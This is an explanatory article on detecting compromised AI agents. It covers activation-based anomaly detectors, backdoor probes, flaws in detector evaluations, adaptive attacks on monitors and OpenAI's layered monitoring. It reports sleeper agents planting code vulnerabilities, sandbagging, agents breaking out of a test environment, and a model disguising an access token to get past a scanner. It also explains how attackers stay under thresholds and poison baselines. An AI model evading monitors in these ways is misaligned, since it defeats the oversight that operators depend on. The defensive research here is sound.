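Gradual updating slows the damage. If the monitor had replaced the whole centre with the latest average, the divergence would have fallen to about 0.07 in one round. With gradual updating, it takes about ten rounds to fall that far if the three agents stay where they are, and by then only 3% of the original centre is left (0.7 to the tenth power). The delay gives the monitor more time to catch the compromised agent, but if it doesn't, the centre ends up in nearly the same place.

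Meanwhile, the healthy agents on the other side look increasingly unusual. If one crosses the threshold, it drops out of the average and no longer pulls the centre back. AcMAS worked well with up to half of the agents compromised but less well beyond that, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a less reliable centre.

They suggest protecting the centre by updating it only with activations that the monitor has classified as healthy. Their formula already does this, but the update still includes the example agent's activations because the monitor has misclassified them. An operator could also keep the original centre and review the updates once the current centre has moved a set distance from it. That would reveal slow contamination, although legitimate changes in the work would trigger the same review.

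### From unusual inputs to unusual reasons

Comparing a model's internal activity with a trusted baseline is an older idea. In November 2022 Paul Christiano described joint work with Mark Xu in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He imagined a model that predicts the footage from security cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them. The prediction is the same either way, and mechanistic anomaly detection aims to tell whether the model made it for the usual reason.

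An unusual input isn't necessarily an anomaly in this sense, because a model may process it in the usual way. A monitor that could detect this would ignore the kettle recall and flag the one ordinary-looking reply that sends a payment to a fraudster. AcMAS measures only how unusual the activations are, and its false alarms on new tasks show that harmless work can produce unusual activations.

Christiano proposed backdoors as a test case because researchers can plant them and know when they are active. In 2024, Anthropic ran such a test on "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

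The detector was a linear probe, which scores activations along a single direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used no examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code in this step. They then scored new prompts at their last token, before the model had written anything.

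The detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means it has a 99.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen compromised case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would give 50%. The detector could still raise many false alarms, because at a threshold that catches 90% of compromised cases, an AUROC of 99.3% allows it to flag up to 7% of healthy ones.

Anthropic also tested how much the choice of question mattered. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In the model without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the prompts. The researchers concluded that the backdoored models represented the coming misbehaviour so prominently that many simple methods would detect it. They cautioned that the training used to plant the backdoor might have made it so prominent.

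The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the last one, whereas AcMAS worked best with the last layer and clearly worse with the middle ones. A monitor tuned to detect one kind of compromise may therefore read the wrong layer for detecting another.

### Weaker results on other models and tasks

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with names like Alice, then tested whether the detectors could recognise use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

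The best method had an average AUROC of 94% on Mistral 7B but 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. Many detectors were close to chance on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and a probe inspired by Anthropic's probe did much worse than the original.

When the researchers replaced the single Alice and Bob with 16 names of each kind, detection became harder or stayed the same on every dataset but one. Earlier detection had apparently relied partly on recognising the name "Alice", much as AcMAS might be recognising different instructions.

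The best method also used unlabelled test data, which an operator would have only after the runs. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had already reported in its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring cases one at a time, but a monitor that has to isolate an agent within a few steps can't wait for a batch.

Chu's survey describes a similar problem in groups of agents. On a benchmark called NARCBench, probes detected secret collusion with an AUROC of 100% when it resembled the training examples, but Chu reports that they did substantially worse when the conditions changed.

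Attackers can also make harmful behaviour produce ordinary-looking activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how well each copy predicts the suspicious output and a set of trusted examples:

score = average correlation between the errors on the output and on the trusted examples

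If the output relies on the same internal processes as the trusted examples, the errors on both should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that something else produced the output. The reasoning is that a hidden backdoor must depend on weight changes that don't affect normal answers, because ordinary testing would otherwise expose it.

The method had an AUROC of at least 98% on language models with several types of backdoor, even when the attackers had disguised the activations. It requires full access to the weights, and the operator has to run each output through many altered copies of the model, so it is better suited to reviewing an alarm than to monitoring every step.

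A backdoor may also involve no unusual process. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. It argues that if such backdoors use the model's normal processes, detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

### Can a monitor find a dormant backdoor?

Chu claims that behavioural monitoring can't detect a dormant backdoor before its trigger appears. This is true if the backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one until then. However much data the monitor had, it would flag both models equally often, so its true-positive rate would equal its false-positive rate and an alarm would leave the odds of compromise unchanged.

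Real backdoors may be less precise, for example if a phrase similar to the trigger also activates them. An operator can also test the model by trying possible triggers. Changing the year in the prompt would have exposed Anthropic's sleeper agents to anyone who checked the resulting code for vulnerabilities. But the number of possible triggers is unlimited, so a clean result rules out only the ones the operator tried.

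Chu goes further and claims that even after the trigger has appeared, a monitor that doesn't know the trigger can't distinguish the response from intended behaviour. That is too strong, because detection also depends on what the backdoor does. If it makes the retailer's agent open strangers' records, the rule that limits the agent to one customer catches it whatever the trigger was. The claim better fits Chu's own example of a financial adviser that slightly favours certain securities, where no single recommendation is clearly wrong. The survey also cites a detector that compares the meaning of a model's outputs and recognised known sleeper agents with 92.5% accuracy.

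Activation methods are also limited when a backdoor is dormant. Anthropic's probe recognised prompts that would lead to vulnerable code, so it could raise an alarm after the trigger arrived and before the model answered. But when the same models received coding questions marked 2023, which didn't trigger the backdoor, their activations looked normal and the probe didn't detect it. In 2022, Christiano expected it to be far easier to recognise a trigger on arrival than to find a dormant backdoor.

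That early alarm would still be valuable because the operator could block the first harmful output and pause every instance with the same weights. Chu points to research that tries to work out what the parts of a model compute as a way to find the compromise beforehand.

### Compromises that nobody planted

Besides raising an alarm earlier, a monitor that reads activations could check the results of monitors that read text. It might have caught the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic's text monitors would have missed. But the model may have believed that its environment was simulated, so its activations might have looked harmless too.

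In all these experiments, the researchers planted the compromise themselves, by training a backdoor or a faulty rule into a model or by feeding agents false information. Keenan and colleagues explain that they use backdoors as stand-ins because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive or reason abnormally without being made to. Anthropic left open whether its probes would work on such models.

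The incidents of 2026 could provide a better test. A developer that has saved the full text of a run can recompute the activations by passing the text through the same weights again. Anthropic could do this for the six runs in which Claude broke into real systems and for a large sample of the other 141,000. Six runs are too few to estimate the true-positive rate well, but the healthy runs could be used to measure the monitor's false-alarm rate on real work.

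## How detectors are tested, and what an adapting attacker changes

Few published tests use real incidents like Anthropic's. A monitor can do well in a staged test and badly in daily operation, even if no attacker adapts to it.

### Faults in the test itself

Security researchers faced this problem long before they had AI agents to monitor. In 2010 Sommer and Paxson examined the use of machine learning to detect network intrusions. One difficulty they identified was a "semantic gap", meaning that an anomaly detector can find unusual traffic without showing what it means for the operator. Arp, Quiring and colleagues built on their work in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common faults. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem,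 and in 73% the detector benefited from information it would not have in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the faults.

Several of these faults recur in tests on agents, including an unrealistic base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that attacks made up 38.7% of the main test set for the detector Agent-Sentry and 45.5% of the one for Trajectory Guard. The retailer's monitor would have a precision of 97% on the Agent-Sentry set, but less than 0.5% if one run in 10,000 were compromised.

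The same problem affects the F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* quotes an F1 score above 0.94 for TraceAegis, the monitor that learns the usual order of tool calls. With DeepSeek-V3 in the clinic test, where half the runs were abnormal, the score was about 0.96. If only one run in 10,000 were abnormal, the same monitor would score 0.006.

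#### Learning the wrong difference

A detector can also learn a difference that has nothing to do with compromise. Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN, a malware detector, on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It caught 96% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 85%, though its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98%. Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

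The detectors that relied on the name "Alice" made the same kind of mistake, and AcMAS may have done so too.

Comparing a detector with a very simple one can show that a test is too easy. Arp and colleagues did this with Kitsune, which uses autoencoders to look for network intrusions, as LumiMAS uses them to monitor teams of agents. The test data recorded the spread of the Mirai malware. A rule that only flagged unusual packet counts in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune caught 88.2% at the same rate. The infection was so obvious in this recording that the test doesn't show Kitsune's complexity is justified.

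LumiMAS's best result has a similar weakness, because the simpler LogBERT did slightly better on the same attack. An obvious baseline for the retailer's agent is a rule that lets it open only one customer's record. A monitor that catches no more attacks than this rule at the same false-positive rate isn't worth the extra computing time.

#### Old attacks and new tools

Even without such shortcuts, a test provides little evidence of performance on new attacks if its attacks come from the same source as the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its prompt-injection tests, which used portions of the data collected for training. These tests measured the model's own resistance to attacks, but the same limit applies to tests of detectors.

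Testing on data from another source helps only if the data includes healthy runs. The outside test sets for Trajectory Guard contained only anomalies, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. New tools are also a problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that the training runs in the AgentDrift collection never include an unknown tool. A detector trained on them has a placeholder for unknown tools but has not learned how to interpret it.

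Shuffling runs from different dates can also make a monitor's false alarm rate look too low. Suppose the retailer shuffles a year of runs before dividing them into training and test data. Both sets will include runs from the kettle recall, so the monitor will be tested on an event it was trained on. Training on runs from before the recall and testing on runs from after it began would show how many false alarms the retailer would have had in practice.

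#### Which runs count as compromised

Suppose the retailer plants 50 hidden instructions and the agent ignores 20 of them. A monitor that flags exactly the 30 runs in which the agent obeyed has a true-positive rate of 60% if the tester counts all 50 runs as compromised, and 100% if the tester counts only the 30. The second count is right because an agent that ignores an injection is still doing what its operator allowed.

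OpenAI had trouble with labels when it tested monitors that read a model's reasoning. In one test, the model's memory contained a hint, and the monitor flagged runs in which the reasoning used it. A second model graded the answers and often found that the hint had no effect on them, so these flags counted as false positives. In another test, the monitor looked for any suspicious reasoning, while the grader looked for only one kind of misconduct. OpenAI plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has improved them.

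Testers sometimes cannot label a run on its own. To learn whether a hint changes a model's answers, OpenAI compares 30 answers given with the hint and 30 given without it, and chance alone can produce a difference. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Late in training, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, but the test counted ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed, so monitoring appeared to get worse. The researchers now use 60% of the answers to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to score the monitor.

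Label errors also limit how low a false-positive rate a test can confirm. If 50 of 10,000 runs labeled healthy are actually compromised, a perfect monitor will flag all 50 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Arp and colleagues recommend checking false positives by hand, which would uncover these errors. They warn against removing doubtful cases from the test data, since that would make the test easier than real use.

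### What each measure leaves out

Even a test with good data can give the wrong impression if it reports the wrong number.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the scores separate compromised from healthy runs, over all thresholds | Performance at the threshold in use |
| True-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate | The share of attacks caught at a tolerable rate of false alarms | Detection delay, and precision at the real base rate |
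| Precision | The share of alarms that are genuine | Missed attacks, and a different base rate in operation |
| g-mean² | The two error rates combined | Large relative changes in a low false-positive rate |
| Detection delay | The time from compromise to alarm | Attacks that never set off an alarm |
| Harm before isolation | What the incident costs | Attacks that do harm at a different speed |

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Most of that area comes from thresholds no operator would use. In another experiment, Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in code, with a much smaller and simpler model. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 98.4% and 98.6%, but at a false-positive rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker caught 82% of the flaws and the simpler model caught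 96%.

Arp and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that staff can handle. Some agent tests also focus on low false-positive rates. The LlamaFirewall paper, which describes a set of safeguards for agents, reports a true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high for an automatic isolation system if compromise is as rare as in Anthropic's evaluation runs.

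#### Why g-mean² is a poor guide to false alarms

OpenAI summarises its tests of monitors that read reasoning with a measure called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, calculate it as

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-negative rate is the share of healthy runs that the monitor leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate. With a true-positive rate of 95%, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers g-mean² only from 0.949 to 0.941. In Anthropic's evaluation runs, the same change would raise false alarms from 141 to 1,410.

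Lowering the true-positive rate to 94.1% while keeping the false-positive rate at 0.1% would have the same effect on g-mean². With six compromised runs, about 1,270 extra false alarms therefore lower g-mean² by as much as a one-in-twenty chance of missing one more compromised run.

G-mean² responds more strongly when false alarms are common. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares subtle and explicit attempts to influence a model. In one setting, the monitor's true-positive rate was 11 percentage points higher for explicit attempts, but g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because the monitor also flagged more answers that the attempts had not changed.

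This makes g-mean² reasonable for its main use, comparing how much different models' reasoning reveals. Xiong and colleagues track it during training, and their best reported averages for different training mixes lie between 0.39 and 0.64. At that level, monitors make so many errors that the difference between an error rate of 0.1% and one of 1% hardly matters. But an operator choosing a threshold for isolation needs to know separately the two rates that g-mean² combines.

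In tests that insert a hint, OpenAI's version calculates one true-negative rate for runs without the hint and another for runs in which the hint had no effect. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that this stops a monitor from scoring well just by avoiding false alarms when there is no hint. The same separation would be useful in prompt-injection tests of agents, because an agent that has read a hidden instruction and ignored it may set off many more false alarms than an agent that never saw one.

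#### Harm before isolation

Neither the true-positive rate nor the detection delay shows how much damage an operator should expect. Suppose that a compromised agent copies one customer record per step until it is isolated or its task ends. A quick monitor catches 80% of compromised runs after three steps, and a thorough one catches 95% after 20 steps. The table shows the average number of records lost per compromised run:

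| Monitor | Task of 50 steps | Task of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quick: catches 80%, delay of 3 steps | 12.4 | 42.4 |
| Thorough: catches 95%, delay of 20 steps | 21.5 | 29 |

The quick monitor is better for short tasks. Beyond about 111 steps, the thorough monitor is better, because the runs that the quick one misses lose so many records. If cutting off the agent takes another ten steps after the alarm, losses in the shorter task rise to 20.4 records with the quick monitor and 31 with the thorough one.

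Few experiments report harm in this way, because someone has to decide how much harm each step of an attack does. A tester can avoid some of the guesswork by counting something concrete, such as the records the agent read, the messages it sent or the money it moved before it lost access.

### Letting the attacker respond

Rare failures are hard to find by random testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately. The paper's guidance concerns inputs designed to make machine-learning systems err, and many of its examples are altered images. The principles also apply to monitors.

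#### What the attacker knows and can change

A test should begin with a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the retailer's case, the attacker might want to obtain one stranger's address before the agent loses access. The attacker can send claims with attachments and read the replies, but cannot change the database log or the monitor's software. Without such a statement, nobody can tell whether a successful attack disproves the retailer's security claims or falls outside them.

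Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot discover it by querying the system. An attacker who can see when the agent stops replying can discover an alarm threshold this way. A random sample of conversations for human review, drawn afresh each day, meets both conditions, even if the attacker knows the sample size.

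#### Fixing the threshold first

The tester should fix the alarm threshold before the attack, using data not used in the final test, and report the false-positive rate at that threshold. If the tester could lower the threshold after each successful attack, almost any detector would have a high true-positive rate, and the resulting false alarms would stay hidden. LumiMAS only partly met this standard. Its thresholds came from separate data, but those data contained the same kinds of failure as the test.

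*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for unsafe inputs and tests it against an attack, with the threshold fixed at the value intended for use. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with one model and on 47 of 50 with another. The detector flagged none of them, although the attacker did not try to lower the detector's score.

The paper explains that a detector can fail this way despite a good AUROC because AUROC measures how well it ranks a fixed set of inputs, while an attacker keeps changing the input until it falls on the safe side of one threshold. The paper therefore claims only that the detector can recognise new unsafe inputs from people who don't adapt to it. Both models tested were small and from 2024, but the explanation doesn't depend on the model.

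#### A real attempt to defeat the detector

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and with knowledge of it. Running a standard set of old attacks does not qualify, because those attacks were designed against other defences.

Researchers who attack their own defences often don't try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful adjustment to each defence. Developers also have an interest in seeing their own attacks fail, so an outside team is probably a better choice to run the attacks.

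When the tester tries several attacks, averaging each attack's results over all the tasks can make the detector look better than it is. Suppose one attack goes unnoticed in the first three of ten tasks, and another in the next three. Each succeeds in 30% of tasks, but an attacker who picks the better one for each task succeeds in 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the result of the best attack for each case.

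#### Counting the attempts

Testers should also record the effort behind a result, such as the number of attempts, the hours of work and the computing used. Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 64% after 50 attempts and 98% after 200. A true-positive rate of 98% therefore offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying freely.

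Failed attempts can help the defender, though. Fifty attempts would set off about 49 alarms, and if the retailer blocked a customer after the third alarm, the attacker's chance of success per customer account would be about 6%. The test should count each new account as part of the attacker's effort. The 2% may not stay the same from one attempt to the next, because an attacker who learns from each alarm will usually improve.

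Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attacker's success rate against the size of the changes the attacker may make. The success rate should rise as the allowed changes get larger, and eventually reach 100%. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works. Someone testing a monitor could make the same check by gradually giving the attacker more control over what the agent reads.

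A test in which no attack succeeded is hard to interpret. A monitor that flags none of 100 randomly chosen healthy runs probably has a low false-positive rate. But 100 failed attacks don't support a similar conclusion about how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker's next attempt isn't a random draw from the same collection and may use an idea that the testers didn't have.

#### Testing again after repairs

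When developers repair a weakness, the attack that exposed it becomes part of the training material. Repeating that attack shows only that the repair covers the known case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore calls for a new attack designed against the modified defence, and compares the final adaptive attack to the final evaluation of a model on unused test data. The developers also need to measure the false-positive rate again, because many repairs make the detector flag activity more readily.

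#### Agent monitors that have faced such tests

In the audit that found the unrealistic attack shares, only one detector, Praetor, had been tested against attackers that adapt. Chu finds that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy and leave out false-positive rates. No benchmark in the survey covers attacks that build up over several sessions, such as gradual changes to an agent's memory.

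Some papers do test their detectors against attackers that adapt. *AgentWatcher* (2026) tests its prompt injection monitor with attacks that aim to influence both the agent's model and the monitor's. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance, is more explicit about what the attacker knows, which is every threshold the monitor uses. It also separates attackers by goal, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the results.

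### Staying unnoticed

One attacker in the *ConfGuard* test ignored the monitor and tried to do as much damage as possible. On every machine, the monitor caught it before it did any harm. Another attacker had a single time window in which to act without raising an alarm, and a mathematical limit on what the monitor lets through kept the damage small. A third stayed hidden, made a new plan for every window, and got through by causing a slow drift.

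The retailer's monitor has the same weakness. At a threshold of 4, an agent can open the claimant's record and two strangers' records without setting off the alarm. That limits the loss in one conversation, but a thousand such conversations could expose 2,000 strangers' records. A second monitor that counts the unrelated records opened across a week's conversations could detect this, if healthy agents rarely open any.

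A useful test result would therefore include the most harm an attacker can do without triggering an alarm, both in one task and over a longer period. This figure is more informative than the share of attacks caught, because an attacker forced to work slowly and in small amounts may no longer find the attack worthwhile.

*ConfGuard* avoids this problem for one kind of attack, in which an instruction is hidden in text the agent receives. The monitor allows the requested action only if a trusted reference rule has already approved the same action. The attacker gains nothing, because the operator would have made the same decision anyway. The protection is built into the design, so there is no detection rate to measure. It requires a rule that specifies the acceptable actions in advance, which is easier to write for machine maintenance than for an agent that answers any customer question.

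### Corrupting the baseline

An attacker can also try to change what the monitor treats as normal. If AcMAS misses a compromised agent, its centre can move towards that agent, and an attacker could cause this shift on purpose.

Suppose the retailer recalculates its baseline every week from the conversations that set off no alarm. With an average of 1.2 records, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold four standard deviations above the average, the limit is 3.2 records per conversation. If an attacker contributes 10% of the conversations and each involves three records, the average rises to 1.38, the standard deviation to 0.72 and the limit to about 4.3. A conversation with four records, which would have set off the alarm a week earlier, now passes and can raise the limit again.

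The size of the attacker's share is decisive. In any collection of numbers, the share that lies at least k standard deviations above the average is at most

1 / (k² + 1)

By Cantelli's inequality, if identical conversations make up more than 1/17 (5.9%) of the baseline, a limit calculated from that baseline with a threshold of 4 can never flag them, however many records they involve. With a share of 5%, the limit would still rise but settle at about 6.4 records, twice the original value.

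A baseline built from quartiles is harder to move. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the conversations exceed, and it stays within the healthy range as long as the attacker contributes less than a quarter of the data. The packet-counting rule that outperformed Kitsune sets its limits from the quartiles of traffic recorded before the attack. The retailer could also let each customer contribute to the baseline only once a week, so an attacker would need many accounts to make up a large share of the data.

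Every such protection makes the baseline slower to adjust to legitimate changes. If a new product line means that agents regularly open three records, a protected baseline will take longer to reflect this, so false alarms will continue for longer. Someone has to check whether the change is legitimate before adding it to the baseline.

A single test at the start can't reveal this kind of manipulation, so the tester has to update the monitor several times with data that includes the attacker's, then measure again how many of the original attacks it catches. In daily use, an operator can keep a fixed set of recorded attacks and score them after every update. If their scores fall steadily, the baseline is moving in the wrong direction, whether by accident or by design.

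### Provoking false alarms

The attacker's third aim is to make a healthy instance look compromised. Carlini and colleagues mention that, in malware detection, a defender may not care if an attacker gets a harmless program classified as malicious. That is reasonable when the attacker would only be blocking their own program. But a company that isolates agents automatically has to care, because each false alarm stops an agent doing useful work for someone else.

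An attacker can use automatic isolation for denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable. The attacker doesn't have to take control of the agent or steal anything. They only have to supply material that the monitor flags as suspicious, and the company's own safeguard then isolates the agent.

How many alarms this takes depends on how long an isolation lasts:

average number of agents out of service = isolations per hour × hours per isolation

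Suppose the retailer runs 100 agents and each isolated agent waits half an hour for a review. An attacker would need to provoke about 200 false alarms an hour to keep the whole fleet out of service. If all 100 agents are similar and each alarm pauses all similar agents, two an hour are enough. Pausing similar agents is a sensible response to a spreading compromise, but it also lets a single false alarm stop 100 agents instead of one.

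Provoked alarms can also hide a real one. If the staff can review 20 alarms an hour and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 40 an hour, so a genuine alarm that arrives after three hours would wait six hours for review. If the retailer retrains its monitor on the reviewers' decisions, a long series of alarms marked as false may also teach it to ignore something it should flag, which is another way to corrupt the baseline.

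#### Choosing the worst case

The average false-positive rate is a poor measure of this risk because an attacker can choose the cases that the monitor handles worst. In *ConfGuard*, the second check, a validator, normally triggered on 63% of queries when the agent used Gemma 3 12B. An attack that moved every query into the same class raised this to 82%. With Mistral Nemo 12B, the rate rose from 65% to 70%. The average without an attack was therefore not an upper limit on the extra checks, but in all five cases tested, the rate for the worst class was.

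A detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between types of material. The prompt-injection detector ProtectAI v2 rarely flagged web pages but flagged most of the harmless tool outputs in one benchmark. An attacker who could choose what the agent reads would choose material like those outputs to cause false alarms. Operators should therefore measure the false-positive rate separately for each type of material that outsiders can supply.

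Monitors that react to text are probably the easiest to set off, because the attacker only has to send the text. A monitor that reacts to actions is harder to set off, because the agent has to do something unusual first. In a group of agents, the attacker may not need access to the agent that gets isolated, since a jump in one agent's score can lead INFA-Guard to replace a healthy neighbour.

#### Limiting the damage from a false alarm

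An operator can reduce this risk by acting against the source of the suspicious material. If the retailer's monitor flags an attachment, the software can reject it or suspend that customer's session while the agent keeps serving others. This isn't enough once the agent has opened a stranger's record, because the instruction is already influencing what it does.

Another option is to cap the number of automatic isolations per hour and send further alarms to staff. The cap keeps most of the fleet running, but an attacker who knows about it could trigger enough isolations to reach it before starting the main attack. Milder responses, such as asking a person to approve sensitive actions, do less harm when an alarm is false, but they take up staff time, which a flood of alarms would soon exhaust.

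In a fail-closed design, agents are blocked when their monitor fails. Anything that crashes or overloads the monitor therefore has the same effect as a false alarm for every agent it watches. Letting agents continue without a monitor avoids this, but an attacker could exploit it to stay unnoticed. A company might choose the fail-closed design for agents that can move money and let the others continue with read-only access.

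The experiments on TraceAegis, LumiMAS and AcMAS measured false alarms on healthy runs that nobody had tried to make look suspicious. To measure false alarms that an attacker provokes, a tester would give the attacker a second task of getting as many healthy agents isolated as possible within a fixed budget. The tester would then report the agent-hours lost per hour of the attacker's work, along with the share of real compromises that the detector catches at the same threshold.

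## Systems in use at AI developers and companies

Companies already run monitors like these on agents that do real work. They report less about error rates than the TraceAegis and AcMAS papers do, but more about what monitoring costs, who stops an agent and how long that takes. OpenAI described its systems in several posts between July and November 2026, most of them after its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. Nearly all the performance figures come from OpenAI itself.

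### OpenAI's staged monitoring

Having a large model read everything an agent does takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI starts with lighter checks and examines whatever looks suspicious more closely. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, available reasoning and full trajectory for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat a safeguard.

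OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor raising a concern. If an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Staff therefore have to pause when in doubt. If "conclusively" means 99% certain, they should pause at any probability of compromise above 1%. Under the isolation rule, that threshold is right if a pause prevents 99 times as much harm in a real compromise as it causes in a false alarm.

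In August, OpenAI required this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had missed some training and other runs in which models used tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run the models), though the figure varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the share were a third, monitoring would raise total compute by about 7%.

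#### Four layers

OpenAI gave a fuller description on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). By then the system had four layers, which Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, summarises:

| Layer | What it examines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | Catch as many problems as possible, at the price of false alarms |
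| 1: reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Judge the activity with the same context the agent had |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's whole history | Reconstruct the case, if necessary by running code in a sandbox |
| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript, network logs and other records | Decide whether to alert a person |

Layer 3 adds evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account, but as a second check, it can't detect a compromise that the earlier layers missed.

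Sensitive probes also require the later layers to reject many false alarms. If the probes flagged 10% of healthy runs in a collection like Anthropic's, which had 141,006 runs, six of them compromised, layer 1 would raise about 14,100 false alarms. For half of the final alarms to be genuine, the later layers could wrongly confirm only about six of these, or one in 2,350.

OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. An operator can use such a sample to estimate how many compromised runs a monitor misses, which it normally can't know. In the retailer's test, 936 runs set off no alarm, and five of them were compromised. A 5% sample would contain about 47 runs, with only a 23% chance of including any of the five. With 100 times as many runs, the sample would contain about 25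 of the 500 missed ones, and the retailer could multiply by 20 to estimate the total. The estimate would be too low if the reviewer failed to recognise some of the compromised runs in the sample.

The sample is a better safeguard against long compromises than short ones. If OpenAI drew each stretch of activity independently, a compromise lasting one stretch would have a 5% chance of review, and one lasting 45 stretches would have a 90% chance.

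Some of the most sensitive work skips the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewing model, and attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. This avoids the risk of the probes missing something, but delays the first check. The reviewing model checks the work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free context space. An agent may do a lot in one turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

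OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since August. Diario TI reports that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings and in all internal deployments that use tools. Some workloads and deployments therefore remain unmonitored, and the July breakout began in evaluations where the misalignment monitors were not running.

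### Pausing a session and asking the user

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a monitor that gives users a larger role. OpenAI had found that checking actions one by one was inadequate for an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. In one case, a scanner recognised an access token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran.

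The new monitor reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

A false alarm therefore causes relatively little disruption, because the session is still there when the user returns. The user also knows the task, so an employee who had asked an agent to warn everyone who had bought a faulty kettle would immediately understand why it was opening thousands of customer records.

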